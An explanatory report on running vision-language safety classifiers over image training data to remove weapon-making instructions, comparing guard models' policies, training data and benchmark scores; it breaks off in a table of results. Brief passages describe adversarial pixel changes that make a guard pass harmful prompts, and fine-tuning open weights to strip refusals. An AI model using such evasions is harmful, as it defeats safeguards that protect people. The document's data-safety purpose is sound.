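# Using vision-language safety classifiers to filter weapons instructions from image training data

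## What guard models are and how filtering training data differs from moderation

A guard model is an AI model trained to judge whether content breaks a safety policy. Early guard models read only text. Newer ones, such as LlavaGuard and Llama Guard 3 Vision, are vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text together and answer in text. Companies mostly use guard models for moderation. The model checks what a user sends to an AI system, or what the system is about to send back, and the operator blocks whatever fails.

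Developers could in principle use the same models for dataset curation, which means deciding which items stay in a training set before training. A developer who does not want a new model to learn weapon-making from pictures might run a guard model over the training images and delete the ones that teach it. The target is procedural hazard, meaning content that shows or explains how to make, assemble or use a weapon, rather than content that merely shows one.

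A news photograph of a soldier with a rifle stays in the training set because it shows a weapon but no procedure. A textbook flow chart for making aspirin also stays, because the procedure it shows does not produce a weapon. An assembly drawing for any weapon part shows both a weapon and a procedure, and should be removed. A museum cutaway of an artillery shell is harder to classify because it exposes the inside of a weapon, often with labels, and looks a lot like an assembly drawing. But it shows roughly where the parts sit, not how to make a shell, so under this definition it stays. A classifier that has learned to spot only weapons will flag the photograph, one that has learned to spot only technical diagrams will flag the flow chart, and either might flag the cutaway.

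### How a vision-language model reaches a verdict

A VLM first passes an image through an image encoder, a neural network trained on pictures. The encoder splits the image into small patches and converts each one into a list of numbers representing its content. A connecting network then converts these lists into image tokens, which have the same format as the tokens (words and pieces of words) that a language model processes. In the LLaVA family of models, which LlavaGuard is built on, image tokens and written text form one sequence, and the language model uses the whole sequence to produce its answer. Other designs feed the image in through separate layers, with similar results.

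The text includes the policy prompt, which sets out the rules for judging the image. *Llama Guard 3 Vision* (Chi, Karn and colleagues, 2024) lists four parts of the model's input: numbered descriptions of the unsafe categories, an instruction to judge either the user's message or the reply, the conversation with its image, and the required output format. The model then generates its answer one token at a time, as any language model does. It answers "safe" or "unsafe" and, if the content is unsafe, lists the categories it violates. In *LlavaGuard* (Helff, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024), the model is asked for a rating, a category and a short written rationale.

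Before the model gives its one-word verdict on whether an image breaks the rule, it assigns one probability to "yes" and another to "no". A developer can turn these into an unsafe score between 0 and 1 by dividing the probability of "yes" by the sum of the two. If "yes" gets 0.6 and "no" gets 0.2, the score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. The developer then chooses how high a score has to be before an image counts as a violation.

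Image resolution limits what a guard model can detect. The encoder that Chi and colleagues use rescales each image into four chunks of 560 by 560 pixels. That is plenty for recognising a rifle, but it may be too little for reading instructions in a dense engineering drawing, because small lettering blurs when the image is shrunk.

Guard models are attractive for a new task mainly because they take the policy as input. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, which presents a text model of this kind, explains that an ordinary classifier instead infers a policy from labelled examples and must be retrained when the policy changes. With a VLM guard, a developer can at least try writing a new rule. When Helff and colleagues gave LlavaGuard the same image under two policies, its verdict changed from unsafe to safe. They had trained it to do this by taking images rated unsafe and adding copies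 with the policy rewritten to permit them. The base VLM they started from described pictures well, but the policy had little visible effect on its ratings. Policy following therefore seems to depend a good deal on training, and it is not obvious that it would extend to a rule as unusual as "flag the instructions, keep the pictures".

### Scoring a classifier

Suppose a developer has 1,000 images, and human reviewers have found that 20 are procedural hazards. The classifier flags 40 images, and 15 of those are real hazards.

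- Recall is the share of truly hazardous items that the classifier flags: 15 of 20, or 75%.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly hazardous: 15 of 40, or 37.5%.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the classifier flags: 25 of 980, or about 2.6%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which here comes to 0.5.

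The same 25 false positives produce a false positive rate that looks excellent and a precision that looks poor. F1 combines precision and recall and stays close to the lower of the two, so flagging all 1,000 images would give perfect recall but an F1 of about 0.04. F1 weights precision and recall equally, though a developer may care much more about one of them.

### Why developers filter training data

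Developers filter training data because knowledge is hard to remove from a model after training. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that if a company publishes its model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can switch off the moderation and fine-tune the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. A model that never learned the material can provide less of it once those safeguards are gone.

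O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this on text in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without biology documents that could bear on bioweapons. Their filter first searched for blocklisted keywords, which can be done on ordinary processors, and flagged 8.42% of the pretraining documents. The other 91.58% were kept. A small text classifier then selected which flagged documents to remove, using an estimated 0.83% of the computation that went into training the model. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document.

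The filtered models did much worse on questions used as a proxy for bioweapons knowledge, and the team saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, over ten times what safeguards added after training had withstood. O'Brien and colleagues caution that someone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run thousands, so an attacker's main bottleneck may be finding good data.

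In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied a wider target, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They built six classifiers, then trained pairs of models, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data, with the same number of examples in each. Filtering lowered accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing gives 25%, filtering removed a third of the model's margin over chance, with no significant drop on harmless tests. The unfiltered model knew rather little to begin with, so the "33%" in the summary of the work makes the effect sound larger than it is. The paper compares costs but doesn't report what share of training compute the filtering used. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run over the whole corpus, so the team scanned it with a fine-tuned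 model much smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Chen and colleagues found that Sonnet, prompted with a written rule, had the best F1 on their test documents, at 0.96 against 0.94 for the small fine-tuned model. But when they added a prompted classifier as a second step in the actual filter, the model trained on the filtered data showed slightly more knowledge of CBRN weapons than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect the synthetic test documents were too different from real training documents. For image filters too, a high F1 on a convenient test set is therefore weak evidence of how filtering will affect the trained model.

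Work in 2026 has mostly strengthened the case for filtering. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. Removing whole documents left their largest model about as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 30 times less compute. Removing individual tokens increased that factor to more than 7,000, and both methods worked better on larger models. An image filter that keeps or deletes a picture together with its caption resembles document filtering, so the factor of 30 is the closer comparison.

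Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used the same medical stand-in and found filtering alone much easier to reverse. After training on 0.10 million tokens of medical text, a filtered model of about 1 billion parameters predicted medical prose as well as an unfiltered one. The figure rose to 2.09 million when they also interleaved training steps that pushed the model away from some of the removed documents. These figures are not directly comparable with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, because O'Brien and colleagues tested their model with factual questions, whereas better prediction of medical prose may owe a good deal to picking up the style. The low figure for filtering alone is still a reason not to think of filtering as permanent.

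Filtering also gives a developer only one model with one fixed set of abilities. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes an alternative called GRAM, developed with the firm AE Studio, which steers what a model learns from sensitive text into modules that the developer can later delete. GRAM matched filtering in models of up to 5 billion parameters. It would still need classifiers to pick out the sensitive text.

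Filtering sometimes fails. OpenAI reused the CBRN filters from GPT-4o on the text-only training data for its open-weight gpt-oss models, and Casper and colleagues cite a study that found the filtering ineffective in that case. They interpret the evidence as showing that filtering out whole domains of science or engineering gives durable protection, while filtering for toxicity or niche scientific topics does not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise finds filtering more effective on broad domains of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. Weapons instructions in images don't fit neatly into either category. They contain precise technical knowledge, which favours filtering, but they are a small part of the data, and the model could learn much of the same knowledge from text.

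All these experiments used language models, and Casper and colleagues list extending the work to other modalities as an open problem. This is difficult partly because images have no equivalent of a keyword blocklist. A string search can check captions and any words that software can read off the image, but it would miss a drawing without words. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* reports that the model was trained on more than 1 billion images, including diagrams, with some filtering. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters for sexual content and personal data, and leaves detecting individual harms for later.

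### How curation differs from moderation

Moderation tools have already been used to filter training data. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* reports that the company used its Moderation API, a content-checking service, and safety classifiers to remove harmful training data, including CBRN material. It adds that filtering alone cannot address harms that depend on context.

Context is probably the largest difference between moderation and filtering training data. In moderation, the guard model receives a request or a reply along with the surrounding conversation. Chi and colleagues give the example of a user who sends a picture of several objects and asks how to buy "this". Whether the request is safe depends on which object the user means. A training image comes with no user or request, and its caption may be poor or missing. There is no intent to assess, so the filter has to judge what a model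 could learn from the picture. A guard model trained on conversations has had little training in making that judgment.

Moderation also happens while the user waits, whereas curation happens offline. In ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI runs classifiers that can refuse a request before it reaches the image generator, and then a multimodal monitor that checks input and output images. A developer curating a dataset can spend days on it, send doubtful cases to a slower model, or repeat the whole pass with a better rule. *Trust the Model* (2025) describes an example from ordinary quality control, in which a large model scored image-caption pairs from 1 to 10 and a compact VLM trained on those scores then removed the bad pairs.

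Violations are also far rarer in training data than in the test sets used to score guard models. Chi and colleagues report a precision, recall and false positive rate for judging prompts that imply about 40% of their test prompts were harmful. Real traffic surely contains a smaller share, but published scores for guard models come from test sets like this one. When Helff and colleagues ran LlavaGuard over the 1.3 million pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, it rated 1.5% unsafe. More than half of these fell in a category that combines weapons with substance abuse. ImageNet has whole classes of rifles and tanks, so few of the flagged pictures are likely to be instructions. When hazards are that rare, even a low false positive rate produces far more false alarms than correct detections.

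Filtering training data is easier than moderation in one way, because moderation faces people who are trying to evade it. Chi and colleagues found that small, deliberate changes to an image's pixels raised the share of harmful prompts classified as safe from 21% to 70%. Hardly anyone has a reason to disguise a diagram on a web page from a future training filter, although someone trying to poison a dataset might.

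Filtering training data cannot replace moderation, however. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could still use hazardous information when the prompt contained it. Presumably a VLM trained on filtered images could also read a weapon drawing that a user uploads, and only a check at upload would catch that.

Mistakes are also harder to notice in training data filtering than in moderation. When a moderation system wrongly blocks something, the user notices and may complain, and the operator can change the rule the same day. No user is there to notice when a training filter wrongly deletes a textbook diagram. A hazard that the filter misses stays in the data, and Casper and colleagues warn that bad curation may become apparent only at the end of a long training run, which the developer might then have to repeat. It is also unclear how many misses are too many. Rathi and Radford raise the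 concern that a model that learns efficiently could pick up a capability from just a few mislabelled examples. Their own experiments are somewhat reassuring, because even weak classifiers filtered usefully, given enough pretraining compute, when they lowered the threshold to increase recall and accepted more false alarms.

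## What each guard model accepts, returns and says about weapons

The table below compares nine guard models that accept images. Some classify an image on its own, and others classify a conversation that contains one. They also differ in how freely an operator can rewrite the policy prompt and in their taxonomies, which are the lists of harm categories and definitions that each model learned in training.

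LlavaGuard and Llama Guard 3 Vision both date from 2024. In 2025, Meta released Llama Guard 4 under the *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025), and Google presented an image guard in *ShieldGemma 2* (2025). Four more families appeared in 2026. *SingGuard* (Bai, He, Li et al., 2026) describes guards from Ant Group that take their rules at run time. *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi et al., 2026) presents a small model that answers yes-or-no questions about content, and compares it with other models, including NVIDIA's Nemotron-3.5-Safety. *SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2026) introduces a dataset of 1.5 million examples and the SafeAtlas Guard models trained on it. OpenAI's moderation endpoint is a hosted service, so less is public about how it works.

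| Guard model | Size (B = billion parameters) and base model | Input | Output | Can the operator change the policy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard | 0.5B and 7B, from LLaVA-OneVision | One image | Rating, category and written rationale | Yes |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 11B, from Llama 3.2 Vision | Conversation with one image | "Safe" or "unsafe", with categories | Operator can drop categories |
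| Llama Guard 4 | 12B, cut down from Llama 4 Scout | Conversation with one or more images | "Safe" or "unsafe", with categories | Not designed for it |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 4B, from Gemma 3 | One image | Score | Yes, but trained on only three policies |
| SingGuard | 2B, 4B and 8B, probably from Qwen3-VL | Text, images or both | Verdict and violated rule, with optional reasoning | Yes |
| Shieldstral | 3B, from Ministral 3 | Text, image or both | Score | Yes, as a yes-or-no question |
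| Nemotron-3.5-Safety | 4B | Text and image | Verdict | Yes |
| SafeAtlas Guard | 2B, 4B and 8B, from Qwen3-VL | Image, alone or with a request and reply | Five-level verdict, score and category | No, 15 fixed categories |
| OpenAI moderation endpoint | Undisclosed | Text, image or both | Flags and scores per category | No |

Other image guards exist, among them GuardReasoner-VL, which reasons in writing before it answers, and LLaVAShield, which judges long dialogues.

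### What goes in and what comes out

Developers curating a dataset should first check what each model classifies. LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma 2 classify the image itself. The Llama Guard models classify a message or reply in a conversation, so a developer would have to put each training image into an invented user message, perhaps with its caption as the text. Calvi and colleagues link this conversational framing to the weaker results of Llama Guard 4 and Nemotron-3.5-Safety on image-only datasets. SafeAtlas Guard can work either way, because its prompt specifies whether to classify the image, the user's request or the reply.

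Weapons instructions often combine a drawing with text. SafeAtlas Guard's image mode treats any visible text as part of the image. Google, however, defines the scope of *ShieldGemma 2* to exclude harm that arises from an image combined with the text laid over it. This limitation matters more for weapons instructions than for, say, gore, because a parts diagram may look like any other piece of machinery until someone reads the labels.

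Llama Guard 4 and SingGuard accept several images at once, which could help with instructions that run over several pages if the dataset keeps those pages together. Most of Meta's multi-image training samples for Llama Guard 4 contained two to five images. None of the nine models is documented as accepting video, so a developer with video data would have to extract still frames first.

ShieldGemma 2 and Shieldstral return a score instead of a bare verdict. Shieldstral's is the unsafe score in its simplest form. Google's formula adds two adjustable settings, a temperature T and a constant α:

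score = (P(yes)^(1/T) + α) / (P(yes)^(1/T) + P(no)^(1/T) + 2α)

With T = 1 and α = 0, this reduces to Shieldstral's formula. Raising T or α moves scores towards 0.5. Raising α has the most effect when "yes" and "no" both have low probability, meaning the model would probably have answered with something else.

The other downloadable models answer in words, but a developer who runs them can usually compute the same kind of ratio for "safe" and "unsafe". Bai and colleagues built this into SingGuard. In hybrid mode, SingGuard stops after its first word if the ratio is high enough. Otherwise, it writes out a check of the content against each rule.

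SafeAtlas Guard's score, which runs from 0 to 100, has a different origin. To label requests and replies, Wang and colleagues ran three existing guards on each item and sorted the 12 possible combinations of verdicts into five levels, from unanimously safe to unanimously unsafe. A middling score for a request or reply therefore mostly reflects disagreement among the three guards, rather than how much someone could learn from the content.

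The last column of the table covers quite different ways of setting the policy. LlavaGuard's policy lists, for each category, what an image should not contain and what it can contain. The operator can move items between the two lists or declare a whole category harmless. SingGuard lets the operator replace the default policy altogether, and its answer must then be the title of one of the new rules, or "Safe". Shieldstral takes a single question about the content. Google invites users of ShieldGemma 2 to write their own policies but fine-tuned the model only on its three default policies, which cover sexual content, violence and dangerous content.

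Llama Guard 3 Vision is less flexible. During training, Chi and colleagues randomly left out of the prompt some categories that the example did not violate, so that the model would learn to consider only the categories listed. This prepares the model for a shorter list of categories but not for new rules.

A guard model's licence matters to curators because they use its verdicts to shape another model. Under the Llama 4 licence, anyone who distributes an AI model created, trained or improved with Meta's models or their outputs must begin that model's name with "Llama". On a plain reading, this would cover a model trained on images that Llama Guard 4 had selected, though a lawyer might argue that filtering is too indirect a use. Companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 4 came out need a separate licence, which Meta may refuse. They include some of the few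 companies that train on billions of images.

### What the policies forbid

Both Llama Guard models use a taxonomy based on one from MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, with the same wording for weapons. Category S9, Indiscriminate Weapons, covers responses that "enable, encourage, or endorse the creation of" CBRN and high-yield explosive weapons. The category is about making weapons, as a curator would want, and would not exclude a news photograph of a soldier with a rifle.

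Firearms come under S2, Non-Violent Crimes, which lists producing unlicensed firearms as an example of a weapons crime. S2 also covers fraud, theft, drug crimes and hacking, so a developer cannot tell from an S2 label whether a weapon is the reason for it. A drawing of a rifle also doesn't show whether the person following it has a licence.

A small homemade bomb fits neither definition well, since it is not a firearm and may not be high-yield. But the model seems to apply S9 broadly. In Meta's sample code for Llama Guard 4, a one-line text question about making a bomb returns "unsafe" with category S9.

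LlavaGuard's category O6, Weapons or Substance Abuse, forbids illegal weapons "with the intent to promote violence or harm" and permits weapons in a legal and safe context. An assembly drawing usually shows no intent, and its legality depends on the country, so it would probably pass under O6.

O6 distinguishes general information from detailed instructions, as a curator needs to, but it does so for drugs rather than weapons. It forbids content about producing illegal substances and allows educational material on how substances are made only if the information is general and omits detailed instructions. Category O5, Criminal Planning, similarly allows images that help people understand how criminals operate, unless they are detailed enough to provide "a roadmap for future crimes". The model might extend O5 to illegal weapon-making, although the category does not mention weapons. The easiest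 fix would be to add O6's sentence about detailed instructions to its rules on weapons.

Google's wording is more direct. ShieldGemma 2's rule on dangerous content prohibits images that facilitate or encourage activities that could cause real-world harm, and its first example is building firearms and explosive devices. The rule applies to the image itself and doesn't mention a response. But it also covers promotion of terrorism and instructions for suicide, so a "yes" could mean any of these. It makes no exception for history or education, so it is unclear whether the museum cutaway of an artillery shell would violate it.

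SingGuard goes further and gives weapon-making its own category. Its full taxonomy has 27 second-level categories, including B3 (Weapon manufacturing and illegal acquisition) and B4 (Weapons of mass destruction). B3 covers making or modifying weapons, as well as trafficking, criminal use, and obtaining dangerous chemicals. B4 includes spreading information about weapons of mass destruction.

SingGuard's default prompt leaves out almost all of this detail. It lists seven broad harm categories, and the one for crime and public safety just includes "weapons" alongside violent crime and other crimes. Read literally, that rule would flag the soldier. A developer using SingGuard for this task would do better to supply the first part of B3 as the policy and leave out trafficking and criminal use.

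Shieldstral has no default policy because the operator writes the question. The taxonomy that Calvi and colleagues used to generate training text has one entry for guns and illegal weapons and another for indiscriminate weapons. Neither heading distinguishes building a weapon from owning or using one.

When OpenAI launched the image-capable version of its endpoint in September 2024, it checked images only for violence, self-harm and sexual content. The endpoint also had a category for instructions on wrongdoing and another for wrongdoing that involves violence, but both worked only on text. None of the image categories would suit an assembly drawing, though OpenAI may have extended the list since then.

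### What the labels attach to

A clause about making weapons is useful to a curator only if the model learned to apply it to images, and the Llama Guard models connect the two only weakly. Their category definitions describe responses, which are always text in these conversations. The models also apply the categories to user messages, including any image, but they judge the message as a whole. For example, a message that contains an ordinary photograph of a pistol and asks how to build one is unsafe because of the question.

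Chi and colleagues trained Llama Guard 3 Vision on 22,500 prompts and 40,034 responses, each paired with an image. Some of the images were dummies that the team added to text from an older guard's training set. The model's F1 on S9 was 0.995, its highest for any category, but this score is for classifying written replies, which a model could do without ever having seen a weapon drawing. Meta trained Llama Guard 4 on roughly three text-only examples for every one with images.

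Shieldstral's training data is even more heavily text, with images in 4.5 million of its 54.1 million samples. For some of the text, Calvi and colleagues had a language model rewrite harmless passages to fit a chosen category but not a closely related one. If building weapons and displaying them were separate categories, this method could teach a classifier much of what a curator needs. The team did not extend it to images, because altering them at scale is difficult. Instead, they wrote about 2,000 questions to ask about existing images, based on a separate list of 14 visual subcategories covering nudity, violence, hate and illegal content. Shieldstral's F1 scores of 88.8% on conventional weapons and 93.6% on weapons of mass destruction therefore concern text, as does Llama Guard's score on S9.

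SingGuard's corpus contains about 2.5 million text samples and 600,000 multimodal ones. Bai and colleagues label the user's query and the assistant's reply separately, and some of the multimodal examples deliberately pair a harmless picture with harmful text. Those examples make sense for moderation, but a model can't learn from them which pictures are dangerous by themselves.

LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma 2 avoid this problem, because in both cases the label belongs to the picture.

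### What the training images show

Helff and colleagues started LlavaGuard's training set with the Socio-Moral Image Database, a research collection mostly of scenes of violence or hate. They then searched Google and Bing until every category had at least 100 images of varying severity. The images in category O6 cover drugs, alcohol and tobacco as well as weapons. One published example shows a soldier with a rifle, apparently at a checkpoint or on patrol, and is judged acceptable in the accompanying rationale. The search results may have included a few diagrams, but the annotators were sorting by legality and intent, so they had no reason to treat a diagram differently from a photograph of the same weapon.

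For ShieldGemma 2, Google generated around 10,000 pictures per policy. A program combined a topic with a social context, a place and an art style, and an image generator drew the result. The published example for dangerous content starts from the topic of terrorism and the sub-topic of arms and ammunition. The result is a pointillist painting of a man firing a rifle into a crowded market. It contains no instructions, even though the policy it illustrates mentions building firearms. Other pictures in the set may show workshops or blueprints, but a generated blueprint may well look technical without containing any usable information.

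Google also added 120,000 real images from WebLI, a collection of about 10 billion captioned web images. It first ran a text classifier on the captions and kept images with a probability above 0.1 of breaking one of the policies. This step could have let in weapon diagrams whose captions plainly described the weapon, but it probably excluded those captioned with only a part number, as technical drawings often are.

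Google's test of its dangerous-content rule on outside data has a similar gap. The team took pictures that UnsafeBench, a public collection, had labelled as self-harm and relabelled them under Google's rule. *ShieldGemma 2* reports the results under danger, but they don't show how the model handles weapons.

SingGuard matters most here because it has the separate category. Bai and colleagues list weapons among the visual risks in their training data, along with crime scenes and violence, but do not describe the images in B3. Their weapon test uses images from object-detection datasets, where the task is to find a gun or knife in a scene.

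The way the team merged public datasets also raises doubt about the B3 label. They matched each dataset's own labels to categories in their taxonomy, then asked a model to confirm the match. Few categories besides B3 and B4 fit a picture labelled simply "weapon", so ordinary photographs of guns may have ended up in B3, which is named after manufacturing. The team also used keywords for each detailed risk to find or generate more images, which could have brought in real instructions. If both happened, the B3 label mixes the two things a curator wants to separate.

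SafeAtlas-VL allows a closer check because Wang and colleagues publish a sample of the phrases they used to find images. Their taxonomy divides 15 categories into 55 subcategories, and two of these, "Weapon" and "Biological and Chemical Harms", concern weapons. For each subcategory, language models wrote ten keyword phrases and more than 150 scene descriptions. The team then used CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches text, to select images from a pool of more than 200 million real photographs and a set of generated images.

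The published keywords for "Weapon" are arms, firearms, armaments and use of weapon. The sampled scene descriptions include weapon activity, a photo containing weapons, weapon use and illegal firearms. All of these describe pictures that show a weapon. The phrases for biological and chemical harms mostly describe hazards, pathogens and toxins, but one mentions illegal chemical production, which is the closest to a procedure. A photograph of a makeshift laboratory would match that phrase at least as well as a page of instructions would. The sample omits most of the scene descriptions, so others may cover plans or manuals.

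SafeAtlas Guard predicts only the 15 broad categories, not the 55 subcategories that Wang and colleagues used to collect images. Both weapons subcategories belong to "security threats", along with hacking and malware, and that whole category accounts for just 3,000 of the 228,727 images with labels of their own. The "dangerous information" category contains 14,264 images, but its two subcategories cover government secrets and financial data, not weapons.

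The policies of ShieldGemma 2, SingGuard and both Llama Guard models include weapon-making, and SingGuard has a separate category for it. But no published description of these models, or of LlavaGuard, Shieldstral or SafeAtlas Guard, documents a category trained on pictures of instructions as distinct from pictures of weapons.

Developers can look into this further where the training data is public. Helff and colleagues released LlavaGuard's dataset, which is small enough that one person could go through the weapons images in a day or so. SafeAtlas-VL would take more work. Its dataset card describes a first release with a million annotations on 594,487 training images, each annotation with one of the 15 broad categories or none. To find the weapons images, a developer would have to repeat the image search within "security threats" and then separate by hand the results that show a weapon from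 those that explain how to make one.

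## Running existing guard models unchanged on image collections

The simplest way to use a guard model for curation is to run it on a collection with its default policy and delete whatever it flags. Researchers have run guard models this way on collections of up to 7.94 million images, and one team then trained new models on the remaining images. These researchers were looking for unsafe images in general, so their results apply only indirectly to weapons instructions, but they still show roughly what a default policy would delete and what it would keep.

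### LlavaGuard on ImageNet

LlavaGuard can place an image in a harm category and still rate it safe. When Helff and colleagues ran it on the 1.3 million photographs in ImageNet, it placed about 105,000 of them in one of its nine harm categories and rated 20,000 of those unsafe. It placed 36,000 in O6, the category for weapons and substance abuse, and rated 11,000 of those unsafe.

LlavaGuard placed 25,000 images in O6 but passed them, which is encouraging because a classifier that reacted to any weapon would probably have flagged most of them. Helff and colleagues looked through the results of an older classifier, which had flagged more than 40,000 ImageNet pictures, and found that it did not separate harmless pictures of weapons from illegal ones.

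LlavaGuard does make that separation, but a curator needs a different one. An assembly drawing would probably pass LlavaGuard's rules on legality and intent, though an audit of photographs could not confirm or rule this out. The 11,000 unsafe images probably include some that show alcohol or tobacco instead of weapons. Helff and colleagues' published examples of violations from their own dataset include a person holding a bottle of alcohol. A developer who deleted all 11,000 images would lose many ordinary photographs and remove few instructions, if any.

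The category may be more useful to a curator than the rating. A developer could ignore the rating, treat everything in O6 as a candidate, and pass those images to a slower model with a better rule. In ImageNet, that would be 36,000 images, or 2.8% of the collection. This would resemble the two-stage text filter in *Deep Ignorance*. Drawings are again the weak point, because LlavaGuard might not assign a harm category to a parts diagram that doesn't look like a weapon.

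The audit's accuracy is also unclear because Helff and colleagues did not measure its precision or recall. They asked three other colleagues to check 105 LlavaGuard assessments each, drawn from ImageNet and several other collections. These reviewers agreed with 88% of the ratings, but they could read LlavaGuard's verdict and rationale before giving their own opinion, which probably raised the agreement. Even at face value, the 12% disagreement rate is eight times the share of ImageNet that LlavaGuard flagged, so the check doesn't show whether most of the flags were right.

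The untuned base model behind LlavaGuard flagged 23,000 ImageNet pictures, about as many as LlavaGuard did, but these included only 22% of the pictures that LlavaGuard rated unsafe. Two models that flag about the same share of a collection can therefore remove mostly different pictures.

### Conversation guards on bare images

Helff and colleagues also compared guard models on test images held out from LlavaGuard's training. Llama Guard 3 Vision had a recall of 0.56% and a precision of 100%. The published recall figures fit a test with about 360 unsafe images, so the model seems to have flagged only two images, both correctly. LlavaGuard's 7B version had a recall of 91% and a precision of 88%. OpenAI's moderation endpoint had a recall of 45% and a precision of 48%.

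LlavaGuard had an advantage here because the same team collected and labelled both its training images and the test images. But that advantage can't explain why a model with an F1 of 0.995 for indiscriminate weapons in Chi and colleagues' tests scored only two out of 360.

The difference is mostly in the task. The 0.995 is for judging written replies, where the image seems to matter little. Chi and colleagues tested this indirectly by altering the pixels of the user's image, without any limit, to push the model towards answering "safe". This raised the share of harmful cases that the model passed from 21% to 82% when it was judging the user's message, but only from 6% to 27% when it was judging the reply. They conclude that the model relies mainly on the text of the reply.

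A training image comes with no reply, so "safe" is arguably the correct label under Llama Guard's categories. Chi and colleagues state that the model is not meant as an image safety classifier.

The image-only tests in *SingGuard* cover more models. Each model receives a picture with no text and classifies it as safe or unsafe. The table shows F1 on four of the six test sets and the average over all six.

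| Model | UnsafeBench | Weapons | Crime scenes | Violence | Average of six sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 0.43 | 0.0025 | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.47 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| LlavaGuard | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| LLaVAShield | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
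| SingGuard 8B | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (general-purpose) | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.1 (general-purpose) | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

SingGuard has some home advantage, because its developers trained it on the training portions of several datasets that they also used for testing.

Llama Guard 3 Vision's score of 0.0025 on weapons corresponds to catching about one weapon picture in 800. Curators could easily misread this column, because the pictures come from object-detection data and a model scores well by flagging any image that shows a gun or a knife. A filter with a perfect score would delete every photograph of a soldier with a rifle. Llama Guard's policy doesn't forbid showing a gun, so its low score is partly the result of following its own rules. The policy can't fully explain its failures on bare images, because the LlavaGuard test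 also includes sexual and hateful pictures, which Llama Guard's categories do cover.

Qwen3-VL-8B and GPT-5.1 score 0.84 and 0.87 in the same column, although neither is a specialised guard model, so recognising a weapon is evidently not the hard part. The column doesn't measure whether a model can tell a picture of a rifle from a page that explains how to build one.

SingGuard's developers also built a harder test, with 10,697 unsafe images and 29,966 that touch on a sensitive subject but are harmless. They wanted to catch models that score well by blocking legitimate medical, artistic or educational material. These harmless images are probably closer to a museum cutaway of a shell than anything in an object-detection set. SingGuard's 8B model had a recall of 96% and a precision of 70%, which works out to flagging about 15% of the harmless images. LLaVAShield caught 99% of the unsafe images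 but flagged about two thirds of the harmless ones. Llama Guard 4 flagged only 8% of the harmless images and missed nearly half of the unsafe ones. (The published row for SingGuard's 4B model repeats its figures from a multilingual text test, so it is best ignored.)

If a 15% false positive rate held for textbook figures that touch on sensitive subjects, an unchanged guard would delete about one in seven of them. That would be a lot to lose to a filter whose rule doesn't target instructions.

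### Why scores differ between papers

Scores for conversation guards on bare images also vary a lot between papers. On UnsafeBench, which has about 2,000 test images, Llama Guard 4 has an F1 of 0.49 in *SingGuard* but scores 7.1 out of 100 in *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how guards respond to changing policies. GuardReasoner-VL scores 0.84 in *SingGuard* and 38.9 out of 100 in *PolicyShiftGuard*. Scores for ShieldGemma 2 and SafeGuard-VL, two guards that judge single images, differ by only six or seven points between the papers.

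The most likely cause is the text that each team put around the image. Guards for single images leave little room for this text to vary, but testers have to invent a user message for a conversation guard. Small choices, such as leaving the message empty or asking "Is this image safe?", could then strongly affect the verdict.

LlavaGuard's scores also vary, though less. The precision and recall that Helff and colleagues report for the 7B model imply an F1 of about 0.90 on LlavaGuard's own test. *Shieldstral* reports 0.81 for the same model on the test images that were still available, but this was the best result of any model on that test. The Shieldstral model had the highest average across UnsafeBench, LlavaGuard's test and VLGuard, at 0.84, compared with 0.78 for the next-best model, OmniGuard.

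A published F1 score is therefore a poor basis for choosing a guard to run unchanged. A developer would learn more by running the guard on a few hundred of their own images, with the exact prompt they plan to use on the full collection.

### Four classifiers on 7.94 million images

*No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026) contains the largest published comparison of default policies. Some of its researchers also worked on LlavaGuard. They wanted to find out whether unsafe training images cause an image generator to produce unsafe pictures, so they needed a safety label on every training image.

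The collection contained 7.94 million captioned, AI-generated images from three public datasets. Friedrich and colleagues labelled each image with LlavaGuard's 7B model and its default policy. They then ran three more classifiers over the whole collection: ShieldGemma 2, Llama Guard 3 Vision and the Stable Diffusion Safety Checker, an older filter for sexual content that came with the Stable Diffusion image generator.

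| Classifier | Share flagged as unsafe | Approximate number of images |
|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard | 1.21% | 96,000 |
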